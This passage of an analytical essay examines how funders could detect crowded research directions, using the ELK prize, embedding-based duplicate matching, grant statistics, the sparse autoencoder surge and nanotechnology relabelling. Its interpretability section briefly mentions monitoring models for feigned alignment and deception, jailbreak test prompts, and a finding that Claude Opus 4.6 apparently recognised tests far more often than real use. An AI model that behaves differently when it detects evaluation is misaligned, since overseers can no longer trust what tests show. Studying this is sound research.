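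The same post suggests a near-duplicate rate of about 82% to 90% for the whole contest, provided that sharing a strategy counts as a close match and the ungrouped proposals all differed. The organisers wrote that the groups they described covered about 90% of submissions, or roughly 177 of the 197, and they described 17 strategies if one close variant counts separately. The rate would be 90% if every strategy had at least two proposals, and (177 − 16)/197 ≈ 82% if 16 strategies had one proposal each and the last had all the rest.

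Sharing a strategy is a loose test of duplication, though, and even proposals with the same counterexample can look quite different. Some entrants penalised reporters that would help another model predict how people behave. Two proposals instead penalised reporters that someone could easily adapt to many different predictors. A deliberately scrambled reporter defeats both ideas, because nobody can easily adapt it to anything. A funder deciding what to pay for next would probably treat the two ideas as duplicates because the same obstacle blocks both, but a funder trying to build up a range of methods might not.

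The organisers found it ambiguous whether some proposals that limited which parts of the predictor the reporter could use deserved a prize. The counterexample to each had the same structure as a published one but was not technically the same.

The organisers grouped the proposals quickly. When the contest closed, they expected to publish the results within about a month, and sorting the proposals was already part of the judging.

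### Whether the contest was oversubscribed

Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center believed it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. Afterwards, it reported that most submissions took approaches it had already considered, and that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be". One likely reason is that the entrants all started from the same technical report and had only weeks to work.

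Prize money is a crude measure of how the value of a proposal changed. The first 30 proposals earned $70,000, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that round, as the wording suggests, the other 167 earned $204,000, or about $1,200 each. Crowding could explain this fall, but so could the rules. When several people sent in a similar idea, the organisers could post a counterexample to it, which every later proposal also had to overcome. The organisers also admitted that their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and the best-prepared people may have entered first.

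Repetition also did much less harm here than it would in a grant round, where a funder could pay for a year's work on a strategy with a known flaw. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and someone who reinvents a known strategy and learns why it fails has gained much of that understanding. The organisers were happy with the number and quality of submissions, several of which contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them.

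The contest is a weak test of early warning. The organisers remarked on convergence in the same post that presented the groups, so the lead time between alarm and acknowledgement is zero. Strictly, there is no alarm at all, because the rule for near-duplicates needs a range from comparison directions and there are no matching figures for other contests. However, the organisers had 30 proposals in mid-January, and sorting those by strategy could have given them at least a month's notice of what the rest would look like.

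A grant-maker could easily adapt the ELK prize's rule about posted counterexamples. Halfway through a call for proposals, it could publish the ideas it had already received several times and ask later applicants to explain what theirs would add.

### Matching proposals by machine

Expert judges can sort 197 short proposals by hand. A call with thousands of applications needs a cheaper first pass, and the usual approach is to compare the texts:

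1. Take the same part of every application, such as the abstract, and remove phrases copied from the call.
2. Run each abstract through an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors.
4. Have experts label a sample of pairs as duplicates or not, and use their labels to choose a threshold.
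5. Count the applications that have at least one match above the threshold, and divide by the total.

For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries and |a| is the length of a. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to see the calculation. Take a = (3, 4, 0), b = (4, 3, 0) and c = (0, 3, 4), which all have length 5. Then cos(a, b) = 24/25 = 0.96, cos(a, c) = 12/25 = 0.48 and cos(b, c) = 9/25 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, only a and b match, and the near-duplicate rate is two in three.

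The choice of threshold matters a lot. In the invented example below, experts labelled 20 of 60 pairs as duplicates.

| Threshold | Duplicates found, of 20 | False matches, of 40 | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

A funder who mainly wants to avoid paying twice for the same project might choose 0.70 and have someone read the matches. For tracking a trend from round to round, 0.80 is probably better. The labelled pairs should cover the whole range of similarity scores. Two applications drawn at random are rarely duplicates, so a random sample would give the experts almost only easy cases.

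The pairs used to set the threshold should also come from the research direction being assessed. Nearly every ELK proposal mentions reporters, predictors and human simulators, so a threshold set on alignment applications in general would probably flag too many of them as near-duplicates. The method could also give a low score to related proposals, such as one to guess the predictor's state and one to defend sensors, which the organisers put in one group. Small variants of one method, which are common in work on sparse autoencoders, are easier to detect automatically.

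### Why more proposals mean more matches

The number of matching pairs is a poor measure of crowding because it rises with the number of proposals even when the proposals are no more alike. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n proposals, so 200 proposals make 19,900 pairs and 400 make 79,800. If one pair in 1,000 matches in both pools, the number of matches rises from about 20 to about 80. In the ELK contest, the number of proposals grew 6.6-fold between mid-January and the final count, from 30 to 197, and the number of pairs grew 44-fold, from 435 to 19,306.

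Counting proposals with at least one match reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each pair matches with probability p, independently of the others, the expected near-duplicate rate is

1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

With p = 0.001, this gives 18% for 200 proposals and 33% for 400. Real duplicates come in clusters, so the formula is only a guide, but a funder whose call doubles in size should expect some increase even if the proposals are no more alike. To correct for this, the funder can compare samples of equal size by drawing 200 of the 400 proposals at random, computing the rate within each sample, and averaging over a few hundred draws. In this example the average would be about 18%.

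The same formula applies to false matches. If no two proposals were alike and the method wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, the measured near-duplicate rate in a pool of 200 would still be 18%. An expert could catch these errors by reading the matched pairs, since there would be only about 20.

### What later funders have published

Since the ELK prize, alignment funders have run much larger rounds. OpenAI launched a $10 million programme in 2023 for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. *Research Highlight*, from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, gives the number of applicants and awards, and the University of Virginia gives the same figures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025) and published the results in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In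 *Strengthening AI resilience*, it also published totals for its separate programme on protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks.

| Programme | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 | 16% |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | 2,700 | 50 | 1.9% |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | about 7% |

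These rates measure competition for funding, which can increase because more people apply or because less money is available. Both happened at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) reports that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund also raised its standard at the end of 2022 because it had less money available. If its ratings were consistent, the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, even though those projects were no less useful than before.

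An outsider would need to know how many applications each direction attracted to tell whether it was crowded, but OpenAI appears never to have published that breakdown for its 2,700 applications. *Superalignment Fast Grants* named several directions of interest, including interpretability and weak-to-strong generalisation (how a strong model behaves when a weaker one supervises it). It promised "lots of low-hanging fruit" and required no experience in alignment, which may explain many of the applications. A few winners are known from their universities. The award at TTIC was for weak-to-strong generalisation, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) describes one for interpretability. These are only a few of the 50 awards, and they don't show what the other applicants proposed.

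A pool of that size contains 3.6 million pairs. If the method wrongly matched one pair in 1,000, it would produce about 3,600 false matches. By the formula above, it would then label 93% of the applications as near-duplicates even if every one were different. OpenAI would have had to use a much stricter threshold or compare applications only within each direction.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call is even harder to assess, because the number and topics of the applications don't seem to be public. According to *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months and asked for a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April. According to MATS's fellowship advertisement, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the foundation's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, but that figure covers far more than the call.

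The call made an unusual attempt to steer applicants. In its guide to the 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) put a star by its favourite topics and a dagger by those where it would set a high bar, and it encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid the dagger topics. This could reduce crowding, but it also makes topic share harder to interpret. A dagger topic might have a small share only because applicants took the advice, while a large share despite the warning would be a stronger sign of crowding than the same share in a call without one.

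For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It published a full list of winners and said that they came from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but it seems not to have released a count of applications by topic. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. The institute promised another round for the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, so there may be no second round to compare with the first.

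Lists of winners are a poor substitute for counts of applications. Open Philanthropy published the recipients of an earlier $15.7 million round by research direction, including interpretability and the measurement of risks. That list shows only what the foundation chose, and a careful funder will favor less crowded directions. If 200 of 800 applications concerned one direction and the funder gave the best five of them awards, out of 60 in total, the direction would have 25% of the applications but only 8% of the awards. An award list also hides near-duplicates when a funder receives ten versions of a project and pays for one.

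Funders could fix this without revealing anyone's ideas. For each direction, they could publish the number of applications, the number of separate applicants and the near-duplicate rate, perhaps leaving out directions with fewer than ten applicants.

### Applications written with AI

The number of separate applicants has become more important because language models have made applications easier to write. Grant applicants have at least as much reason to save time as the researchers whose position papers the NeurIPS detector flagged, and they can use a model to turn a first application into a second with little extra work.

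Suppose 200 researchers each send one application, 40 of them on the same direction. In the next round, those 40 each send two versions of their project and everyone else still sends one. The direction now has 80 of 240 applications, so its topic share has risen from 20% to 33%, and all 80 have a near-duplicate. Two of the five signals now point to a rush into the direction, though no researcher has joined it. The extra applications still take up reviewers' time, so the shortage of expert reviewers that Carlini described can get worse even when the field isn't growing.

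When some applicants send several proposals, the topic share can be corrected by counting people instead of applications, and the near-duplicate rate by comparing only proposals from different applicants. The ELK organisers let people send several proposals but gave no separate prize for each, which removed most of the reward for sending variants. The 30 proposals in the first round came from 25 people, so only a few people can have sent more than one.

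Similarity between different applicants' proposals is harder to correct for. If many people ask the same model to improve their abstracts, the abstracts may become more alike even when the projects don't. If polishing added 0.05 to every similarity score, pairs that used to score 0.75 would reach a threshold of 0.80. Funders could detect this shift by collecting new expert labels in each round. But applicants may also ask the model for ideas, and those who give it the same call for proposals may well get similar suggestions. In that case the projects themselves are duplicates, and funding several of them would waste money regardless of who wrote the text.

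Comparing a direction with others in the same round can help show whether a rise in near-duplicates comes from crowding or from a change in how applicants write. If the near-duplicate rate rises from 10% to 20% in one direction and from 10% to 19% in the rest of the pool, the likely cause is something that affects all applicants, such as the use of AI. If the rate stays at 10% in the rest of the pool, crowding is the better explanation, though researchers in that one direction may have started using AI tools earlier than the others.

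Short applications are the most prone to near-duplication. A model can write a 300-word expression of interest in seconds, and 300 words leave little room for the details that distinguish two projects. Longer proposals would be easier to tell apart, but in a two-stage process the funder sees them only after the first cut. The UK institute shortlisted 101 of its 800 or so applicants for full applications, so a near-duplicate rate computed on those 101 would mostly reflect the reviewers' choices.

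## Sparse autoencoders: rising counts and the novelty of each paper

The ELK entrants mostly repeated one another by accident. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders, which became popular in alignment later, could read one another's papers, and within two years they had published a series of close variants of one method. This can mean that researchers have run out of new ideas or that they are fixing the method's faults one at a time, and the number of papers alone is not enough to tell which.

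### How a sparse autoencoder works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations a neural network performs internally. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that this happens because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions across many neurons that each stand for one concept.

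A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for these directions. It takes the model's activations at one point, a list of numbers h, and an encoder turns them into a list of feature strengths, z. This list is usually much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as

ĥ = b + Dz

where each column of D is the direction of one feature and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give in its common form as the average of

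|h − ĥ|² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose h = (3, 4), b is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. If Ω adds up the strengths and λ = 1, the penalty is 7 with two features and 5 with one, so training favours the single feature.

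As a side effect, this penalty makes the SAE understate the strength of every active feature, which researchers call shrinkage. If the strength of the third feature drops from 5 to 4.5, the reconstruction error rises by 0.25 but the penalty falls by 0.5, so the total loss falls from 5 to 4.75. Shrinkage was one of the faults that researchers designed later variants to fix.

The loss does not require features to be understandable to people, so researchers check this after training. For instance, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature and then predict the feature's activity on new texts.

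### From the first papers to the 2024 variants

Lamsiyah and colleagues trace a precedent to sparse sentence embeddings from 2018. The surge began in autumn 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately a team at Anthropic, reported that SAEs could split a language model's activations into features people could interpret. Safety researchers hoped to use SAEs to detect, for example, whether a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

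Large laboratories quickly committed to SAEs. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In July 2024 the company released Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for its Gemma models, so outside researchers no longer had to train their own.

Much of the new work was about the SAE itself. Gated SAEs appeared in April 2024, JumpReLU SAEs in July, and BatchTopK SAEs in December. TopK SAEs also appeared that year.

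### What Google DeepMind tested

By early 2025 the DeepMind team wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for a task that people cared about for other reasons. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including when a jailbreak disguised it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025.

They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses every number in the activations. They trained on 4,046 prompts, validated on 1,014 and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Both sets also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as to count its words or repeat it in capitals.

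The baseline was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by a weighted sum of its activations, using weights learned from labelled prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. About 20 features together fit it and also did well on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

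SAEs also lost information needed for the task. When the team gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

One finding favoured SAEs. An SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes well, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a correction prompted by an SAE.

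The test also left SAEs almost no room to beat the baseline, which scored 0.999. The team could not say why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle, or these SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly.

A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had published a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared SAE probes with simpler methods on many datasets. SAE probes did better on some of them, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes did better only where many labels were wrong, or possibly where data were scarce. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said they were fooled several times by promising results that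 vanished once they found a strong baseline.

Earlier papers reporting successes with SAEs had rarely compared them with a well-built simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes several of these successes as detailed studies of a single example, with baselines of varying rigour, and notes that few negative results had been published. A funder could have found this out in 2024 by reading a dozen SAE papers and counting how many made this comparison.

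Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but not enough on its own to change course. They also cited negative findings on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model), steering (editing activations to change behaviour) and detecting deception. Together, these results led them to give basic SAE research a lower priority and to speculate that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They still expected SAEs to help with exploring models and debugging datasets.

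That post sets the acknowledgement date at March 2025, but it only partly fits the definition of oversubscription. Smith and colleagues thought the large investment had been most justified while SAEs might transform interpretability, and they lowered their hopes because the tests went badly. The tests would have gone just as badly with half as many researchers in the field. Their narrower complaint about crowding was that far too much work went into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and too little into the faults that held SAEs back in practical tasks.

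### The count and share alarms

The arXiv keyword dataset has a series for mechanistic interpretability that also covers SAEs and probing. The table compares this series with the dataset's combined count of safety preprints.

| Year | Interpretability | All safety | Ratio | Growth in count | Growth in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 19.7% | – | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19.0% | 1.2× | 1.0× |
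| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14.0% | 1.5× | 0.7× |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 11.7% | 2.1× | 0.8× |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17.2% | 2.6× | 1.5× |

The count alarm fires only on the total for 2025, which was complete in January 2026, so its lead time is minus ten months. The share alarm never fires. In 2024, when SAE variants were multiplying, interpretability's share of safety research fell because the whole field grew 2.5-fold. To double its share that year, a direction would have needed nearly five times as many papers as the year before.

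A rolling twelve-month count would have given very little extra warning. If growth sped up steadily from 2.1-fold in 2024 to 2.6-fold in 2025, the rolling count would have crossed the threshold in late November 2025, about a month before the calendar-year count but eight months after DeepMind's post.

The ratio is also rough, because the two counts come from different searches. *Whose Safety?* avoids this problem by sorting one pool of conference papers with one set of definitions. Based on its percentages, interpretability and related work grew from 19 of 34 safety papers in 2020 to about 417 of 1,282 in 2025. The number of these papers rose 22-fold while their share fell by two-fifths, so a funder looking only at the share would have thought interest in the topic was declining.

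The result changes again if the denominator is machine learning as a whole. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. The topic's share of those venues at least doubled unless the venues grew more than 1.85-fold, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together grew only about 1.4-fold. So the share alarm is probably triggered when the topic is measured against all of machine learning, but not when it is measured against safety research. A funder choosing between safety directions needs the safety denominator, but it is likely to hide a surge whenever safety research as a whole is booming.

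The choice of database matters at least as much. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found three papers from 2022, nine from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Web of Science consists largely of journals and conference proceedings, and leaves out blog and forum posts. The totals meet the count rule in both 2023 and 2024, and would put the latest alarm in January 2025, two months before DeepMind's post. But 23 papers is far below the minimum of 100 used for adversarial examples. They ran the search in May 2025, and a funder searching in January would probably have found fewer papers, since databases take time to add them.

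### Counting sparse autoencoder papers alone

All these series cover interpretability in general, while DeepMind's complaint was about SAEs. A monthly count of SAE papers would be a fairer test, but no one seems to have published one.

An alarm based on paper counts would very likely have come earlier. Few SAE papers on language models appeared before autumn 2023, so almost any level of activity in 2024 would have been more than 2.5 times the 2023 total. With yearly counts, the alarm would have come in January 2025, for a lead time of two months. With rolling counts, it could have come some time in 2024.

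That alarm would have meant little, though, because any new method that attracts interest grows 2.5-fold in its first full year, including those that later succeed. Defining directions more narrowly triggers the alarm earlier but causes more false alarms. The 100-paper minimum would prevent many of these, and it might have prevented the SAE alarm too. The keyword series has 257 papers for 2024, so 39% of them would have had to be on SAEs to reach the minimum. That many may have been, but Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed only 138 SAE studies in language processing across all years up to autumn 2026.

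A funder can count the papers itself by searching titles and abstracts for "sparse autoencoder" and grouping the results by month of first posting. It should fix the search terms beforehand and check a sample by hand, because the phrase was in use before it was applied to language models.

### Measuring novelty

Counts show how many papers there are but not how much each one adds. Novelty per paper tries to measure this from the text. With the embeddings and cosine similarity described for matching ELK proposals, the novelty of a paper p is

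novelty(p) = 1 − average of cos(p, q) over the k most similar earlier papers q

If k = 3 and the closest earlier papers have similarities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82, the average is 0.86 and the novelty is 0.14. Using several neighbours makes the score less sensitive to one odd match.

The score falls as the number of earlier papers grows, even if researchers are as inventive as before. Imagine n earlier papers scattered at random in a space of d dimensions. The number within distance r of a new paper is roughly c·n·r^d, where c is a constant. The nearest one lies at about the distance where this number reaches 1, so

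r ≈ (cn)^(−1/d)

Doubling the number of papers, n, multiplies the expected nearest distance, r, by 2^(−1/d), where d is the number of effective dimensions. These are the independent directions along which papers in one field mainly differ, and there are far fewer of them than the hundreds of entries in an embedding. Doubling the corpus cuts the expected nearest distance by about 13% with five effective dimensions, 7% with ten, and 3% with 20.

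The novelty score falls faster than the nearest distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so the score varies with the square of the distance and drops by about 13% each time the number of papers doubles when d = 10. The keyword series contains about 103 interpretability preprints from 2020 through 2021 and about 1,220 from 2020 through 2025. With the same d, this 12-fold increase would lower the nearest distance by about 22% and novelty by about 39%. A funder might take that drop as evidence that the field was exhausted, even though growth in the number of papers would be enough to produce it.

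The funder can correct for this as it would for near-duplicates, by comparing every new paper with equal-sized random samples of earlier papers. A sample can be no larger than the smallest corpus, so here it might hold 100 papers. A fall in the corrected score would suggest that new papers really are becoming more similar to earlier ones. However, a sample of 100 from about 1,220 papers has only an 8% chance of including any particular one, so it will usually miss the single paper that a new one copies. The funder still needs the near-duplicate rate to detect such copying.

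The comparison corpus of earlier papers also has to cover a wide enough field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers in natural language processing at first criticised mechanistic interpretability for "rediscovering" methods they already had. If the corpus starts with the first paper to use the newer name, a rediscovery scores as new. Leaving out blog posts has the same effect, because an idea may appear on a forum a year before it appears in a paper.

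No public series of corrected novelty scores for SAE papers seems to exist, so it is unclear when, if ever, this signal would have raised an alarm. The SAE variants give some idea of what it would have measured.

### What the variants changed

| Variant | First appeared | What it changed | What comparisons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | April 2024 | Decides separately which features are active and how strong they are | More reconstruction error than a modified JumpReLU at equal sparsity |
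| TopK | 2024 | Keeps a fixed number, K, of features for each input | Can recover far fewer true features when K is too high |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Learns the threshold a feature must pass to be active | Some features are active very often and seem to have no clear meaning |
| BatchTopK | December 2024 | Shares out a total number of active features across a batch of inputs | Less reconstruction error than TopK, mixed results against JumpReLU |
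| Matryoshka | By March 2025 | Nests small sets of features inside larger ones | Less feature absorption |
| Group Bias Adaptation | By 2026 | Controls how often groups of features are active | Near-perfect or near-useless, depending on its assumptions |

The findings on Gated, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs come from Smith and colleagues, and the rest from Lamsiyah and colleagues.

All four variants from 2024 changed the same part of the method, which is how it chooses active features and sets their strengths. Their papers share most of their vocabulary, so a text comparison would probably score the later ones as low in novelty. The variants competed mainly on reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Kantamneni and Engels came to think that this measure "may not be a great proxy" for success at the tasks people care about, so repeated improvements on it could leave the method no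 more useful.

Comparisons between variants also depend heavily on their settings. In an artificial test with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20 and 23.4% when K was 50. Group Bias Adaptation recovered 100% when its assumed feature frequencies included the true ones, and 3.9% when they did not. A new variant can easily look better than an old one if its inventors tune it and leave the old one at a poor setting. Lamsiyah and colleagues want comparisons to use the same data, the same average sparsity and the same way of inserting the SAE into the model.

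A funder deciding whether to pay for the next SAE variant can learn more from comparisons with methods that use no SAE. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether editing a model's activations can control the language it answers in. A direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, and a direction built in the same way from SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers of the model, so SAEs may not account for the whole gap. Still, a new variant that lowers reconstruction error by a few per cent is unlikely to close the gap.

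### Engineering and replication

A run of similar papers can be necessary engineering. Shrinkage was a real fault that needed fixing, and so was feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, if an SAE has one feature for European cities and another for Paris, the general feature may not activate on "Paris" because the specific one already carries the information. This could be serious in a safety monitor, because an inactive feature would not prove that the concept was absent.

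Matryoshka SAEs appear to have reduced absorption substantially. Smith and colleagues call them a "fairly incremental change" to the loss, and also one of the more hopeful recent developments. On novelty alone, the Matryoshka paper would probably rank beside variants that only lowered reconstruction error. It differed from them by starting from a known fault and showing improvement on it. Grant reviewers can ask which fault a project addresses and what measurement would show that the fault had shrunk.

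Similar projects may also be replications, and the decision at DeepMind depended on several groups running much the same test. The last of these studies would have scored lower on a measure of novelty, although the agreement between the studies persuaded the team. That agreement was less independent than it looks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the post and the paper on unlearning. Apollo Research, which found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, is a separate organisation.

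Other useful checks repeat someone else's procedure with one thing changed, so they read very much like the studies they check. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study that computed standard interpretability scores for SAEs on models with random weights. In several settings, the overall scores were similar to those for trained models, so a good score need not reflect anything a model has learned.

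How often close repeats in alignment are deliberate checks is unclear, but open verification seems to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With no cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95% interval is

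3.84 / (n + 3.84)

or 27.8% for n = 10. Only two of the ten papers dealt with mechanistic interpretability, and for n = 2 the same formula gives 66%, so the pilot reveals almost nothing about that topic alone. One person did all the coding. The measure is also demanding, because a paper can cite a check of its own claim only if somebody finished the check before publication. A replication published a year later would not count.

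Even so, a funder shouldn't assume that similar proposals are replications. It can ask applicants which result they intend to check and what outcome would count against that result. If they can't answer, the funder can treat the proposal as a probable duplicate.

### Who paid for the surge

The dataset that supplies the keyword counts lists only about $1.04 million in itemised grants to interpretability, which almost certainly understates the field's funding. Another $83.6 million in the dataset has no specific safety direction, and Open Philanthropy's earlier $15.7 million round included interpretability. Fellowships fall under field-building, the largest category at $326 million.

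Fellowships clearly contributed to this research. Kantamneni and Engels did their study in the group that Nanda mentors at MATS, a research fellowship. Their post acknowledges this, and MATS lists the paper among its fellows' work. The fellowship helped pay for the evidence against the method. Nanda also co-authored the papers on Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, so a small circle of researchers produced a large share of the variants and much of the criticism.

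Laboratories probably contributed far more, but they don't publish what they spend on individual research topics. The DeepMind post has eight authors. If each worked full-time and cost $150,000 a year, a low guess for such a company, the total would be $1.2 million a year, more than all the interpretability grants in the dataset. The dataset also records $50 million from investors for Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools.

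A philanthropic funder that had stopped making SAE grants in 2024 would therefore have slowed the surge very little. It could have had more influence by funding work that the labs were slow to produce, such as tests against strong baselines. Funders could also look at the training of new researchers, because the topics mentors choose one year partly determine the next year's papers.

### The method and the field in late 2026

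Researchers are still publishing variants. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, June 2026) introduces one that looks for structure in groups of directions instead of single ones. Other recent variants make features change smoothly over the course of a text, or vary the number of active features with the complexity of the input. These depart further from the original design than the 2024 variants did. That could be a sign of recovery, or people could be trying new modifications because the old ones have stopped producing improvements.

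Lamsiyah and colleagues now give SAEs a limited role. They recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe when researchers already know what to detect, and first trying directions taken directly from a model's activations when the goal is to control its output. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, or want one set of features for many different questions. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain useful for a similar purpose.

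Hopes for SAEs have fallen, but interpretability research as a whole has not shrunk. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* projects 300 to 500 papers a year on mechanistic interpretability by 2027, up from 100 in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into readable text. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, it indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real conversations. A funder who left interpretability altogether because of DeepMind's post would have missed work like this.

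## Nanotechnology after 2000: researchers who relabel their work

The word "nanotechnology" covers almost any deliberate work on very small structures, so when governments began to fund it, many researchers could join the field by relabelling their existing work. It is easier to tell whether a paper uses a sparse autoencoder, because that is a particular method.

### A field defined by size

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies, and its budget grew over the following years. Nanotechnology is usually defined as the study and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a scale at which a material can behave differently than it does in larger pieces. This definition specifies a size but not a problem or method. Chemists were making gold particles that small in the nineteenth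 century, many industrial catalysts contain metal particles in the same range, and a typical protein is a few nanometres across. A chemist, a metallurgist and a biologist could therefore all truthfully claim to work in the new field. Selin (2006), in *Time & Society*, called nanotechnology "a cloudy accumulation of various disciplines".

Some of this breadth was deliberate. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) follows five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Two of them, futurists and government officials, formed the core of the field, and at first they widened its boundaries to attract more money and cultural support. Grodal distinguishes a field's symbolic boundary (roughly, the shared idea of what the field is) from its social boundary (who belongs to it). Core communities try to keep the two aligned, but Grodal argues that communities that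 identify only weakly with the field pursue their own interests, whether or not this misaligns the boundaries.

Relabelling lets a laboratory join the field without doing what its founders had in mind. The new label isn't necessarily false. A catalyst chemist who adds "nano" to a proposal may be describing the particles correctly, even if the work would have gone ahead anyway.

### Why counting the label misleads

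Measuring the growth of nanotechnology requires choosing search terms. A search for words beginning with "nano" also finds nanoseconds, nanograms and, if it ignores capital letters, the formula for sodium nitrate, NaNO₃. A list of exclusions can remove these matches, but the search will still miss older papers on colloids and catalysts that never used the prefix.

The growth in labelled papers is the product of two things:

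growth in labelled papers = growth in the work × growth in the share of it that carries the label

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists publish 1,000 papers on nanometre-sized structures in one year and 1,100 in the next, and that the share labelled "nanotechnology" rises from 20% to 70%. The number of labelled papers then grows 3.85-fold (1.1 × 3.5), from 200 to 770. That is well above the 2.5-fold threshold for the count alarm, although the research has grown by only 10%.

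To separate new work from relabelled work, an analyst would have to choose a set of topics or researchers before the programme starts and track both the work and the terms used to describe it. There seems to be no accepted estimate of how much of nanotechnology's growth after 2000 was existing chemistry and materials science under a new name.

Counts of companies have a similar problem. Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley compared executives' use of the nanotechnology label with their firms' technical capabilities in *Hedging Your Bets*. Some executives claimed the label, some distanced their firms from it, and others hedged. Technical capability alone did not explain the choice. A count of self-described nanotechnology firms could therefore include companies with little relevant technology and omit others with plenty.

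For an earlier talk, *Categorizing a Field*, Grodal (2009) drew on 77 interviews, 25 ethnographic observations and 12,774 articles from the five communities, mainly covering 1984 to 2005, and found that the communities used the label differently. The word "nanotechnology" in an article might have meant one thing from an official and another from a scientist.

### What it costs to move a scientist

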